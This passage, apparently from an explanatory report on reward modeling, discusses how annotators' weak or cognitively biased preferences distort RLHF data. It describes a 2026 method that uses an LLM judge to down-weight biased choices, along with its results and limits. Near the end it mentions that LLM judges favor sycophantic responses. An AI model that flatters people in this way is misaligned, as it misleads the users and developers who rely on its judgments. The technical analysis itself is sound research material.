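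This removes habits in reporting strength, but it can't correct a distortion in how strongly the annotator feels. Such a distortion can change the order of the gaps even if it keeps the scores in order. In the earlier example, the true gap is 3 between the top and middle responses and 1 between the middle and bottom responses. Someone who feels the values as 0, 1 and 2 would report that the two gaps are equal.

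When Kaufmann and colleagues used annotators' own reports from MultiPref, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Using the level of agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair raised accuracy by 3.0 points. But agreement has the weakness that Whitfill and Slocum describe, since four people can easily agree about something as minor as a spelling error.

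Reports of weak preferences may be especially unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let participants say that a response was "slightly better" or "much better". In the repeat test described earlier, the slight preferences were so inconsistent that the paper's models were tested only on the strong ones.

### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

A developer could also try to identify distorted choices and learn less from them. In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed using an LLM judge for this. The judge estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and the method turns this into a weight:

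β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − D))).

The reward model then uses β times the score gap to predict the choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight is 0.5, and *k* sets how sharply the weight falls around it. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30, so the method came close to either keeping or discarding each choice. A choice with a D of 0.3 got a weight of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 got 0.05.

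Horter and colleagues tested it on questions designed to reveal cognitive biases. One well-known question describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people pick the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with a typical biased one and simulated four choices between them, three for the biased answer and one for the correct answer.

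A standard reward model trained on these labels would score the biased answer about 1.1 points higher than the correct one. Using the same lower weight for every choice would only widen the gap. But if the judge gives the biased answer a D of 0.5 and the correct one a D of 0.3, the correct answer scores about 2.6 points higher, even though it has only a quarter of the votes.

The researchers trained reward models on the simulated choices, used them to train language models, and counted how often these gave the correct answer:

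| Questions | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with the judge's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 test prompts covering 29 biases | 42.4% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 21 test prompts covering 8 biases | about 41% | about 10% | 49.2% |

In the smaller test, the improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance. In the larger one, the method still helped when the researchers changed the share of biased labels. The language model answered correctly 82.7% of the time with equal numbers of biased and correct labels, and 53.5% of the time with five biased labels for each correct one.

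The method depends on the judge's ability to recognize each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with equal weights. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find the types the judge systematically got backward, and reversed its verdicts for those.

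The labels were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often real annotators make these errors or whether a judge could spot them. Every simulated mistake was a known bias, and every question had one correct answer and one biased one. In ordinary preference data, an annotator may pick a long response partly for its padding and partly for a useful explanation, and there may be no correct answer to check the judge against. Like annotators, LLM judges favor assertive and sycophantic responses, so they might give full weight to choices that reflect this bias.

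We also can't tell how much the simulated choices contributed. If the judge can usually recognize the biased answer, a developer might do as well by training on the judge's verdicts alone. The researchers' comparisons with fixed and random weights don't test this.

Even a perfect judge would not recover the true gaps. If it removed every choice of the middle response over the top one in the earlier example, the top response would win 100% of the remaining comparisons between the two, and their Bradley–Terry gap would keep growing for as long as training continued. The distorted choices made that gap 1 when it should have been 3, but they were also the only evidence of its size, because Bradley–Terry estimates a gap from how often the lower-ranked response wins.
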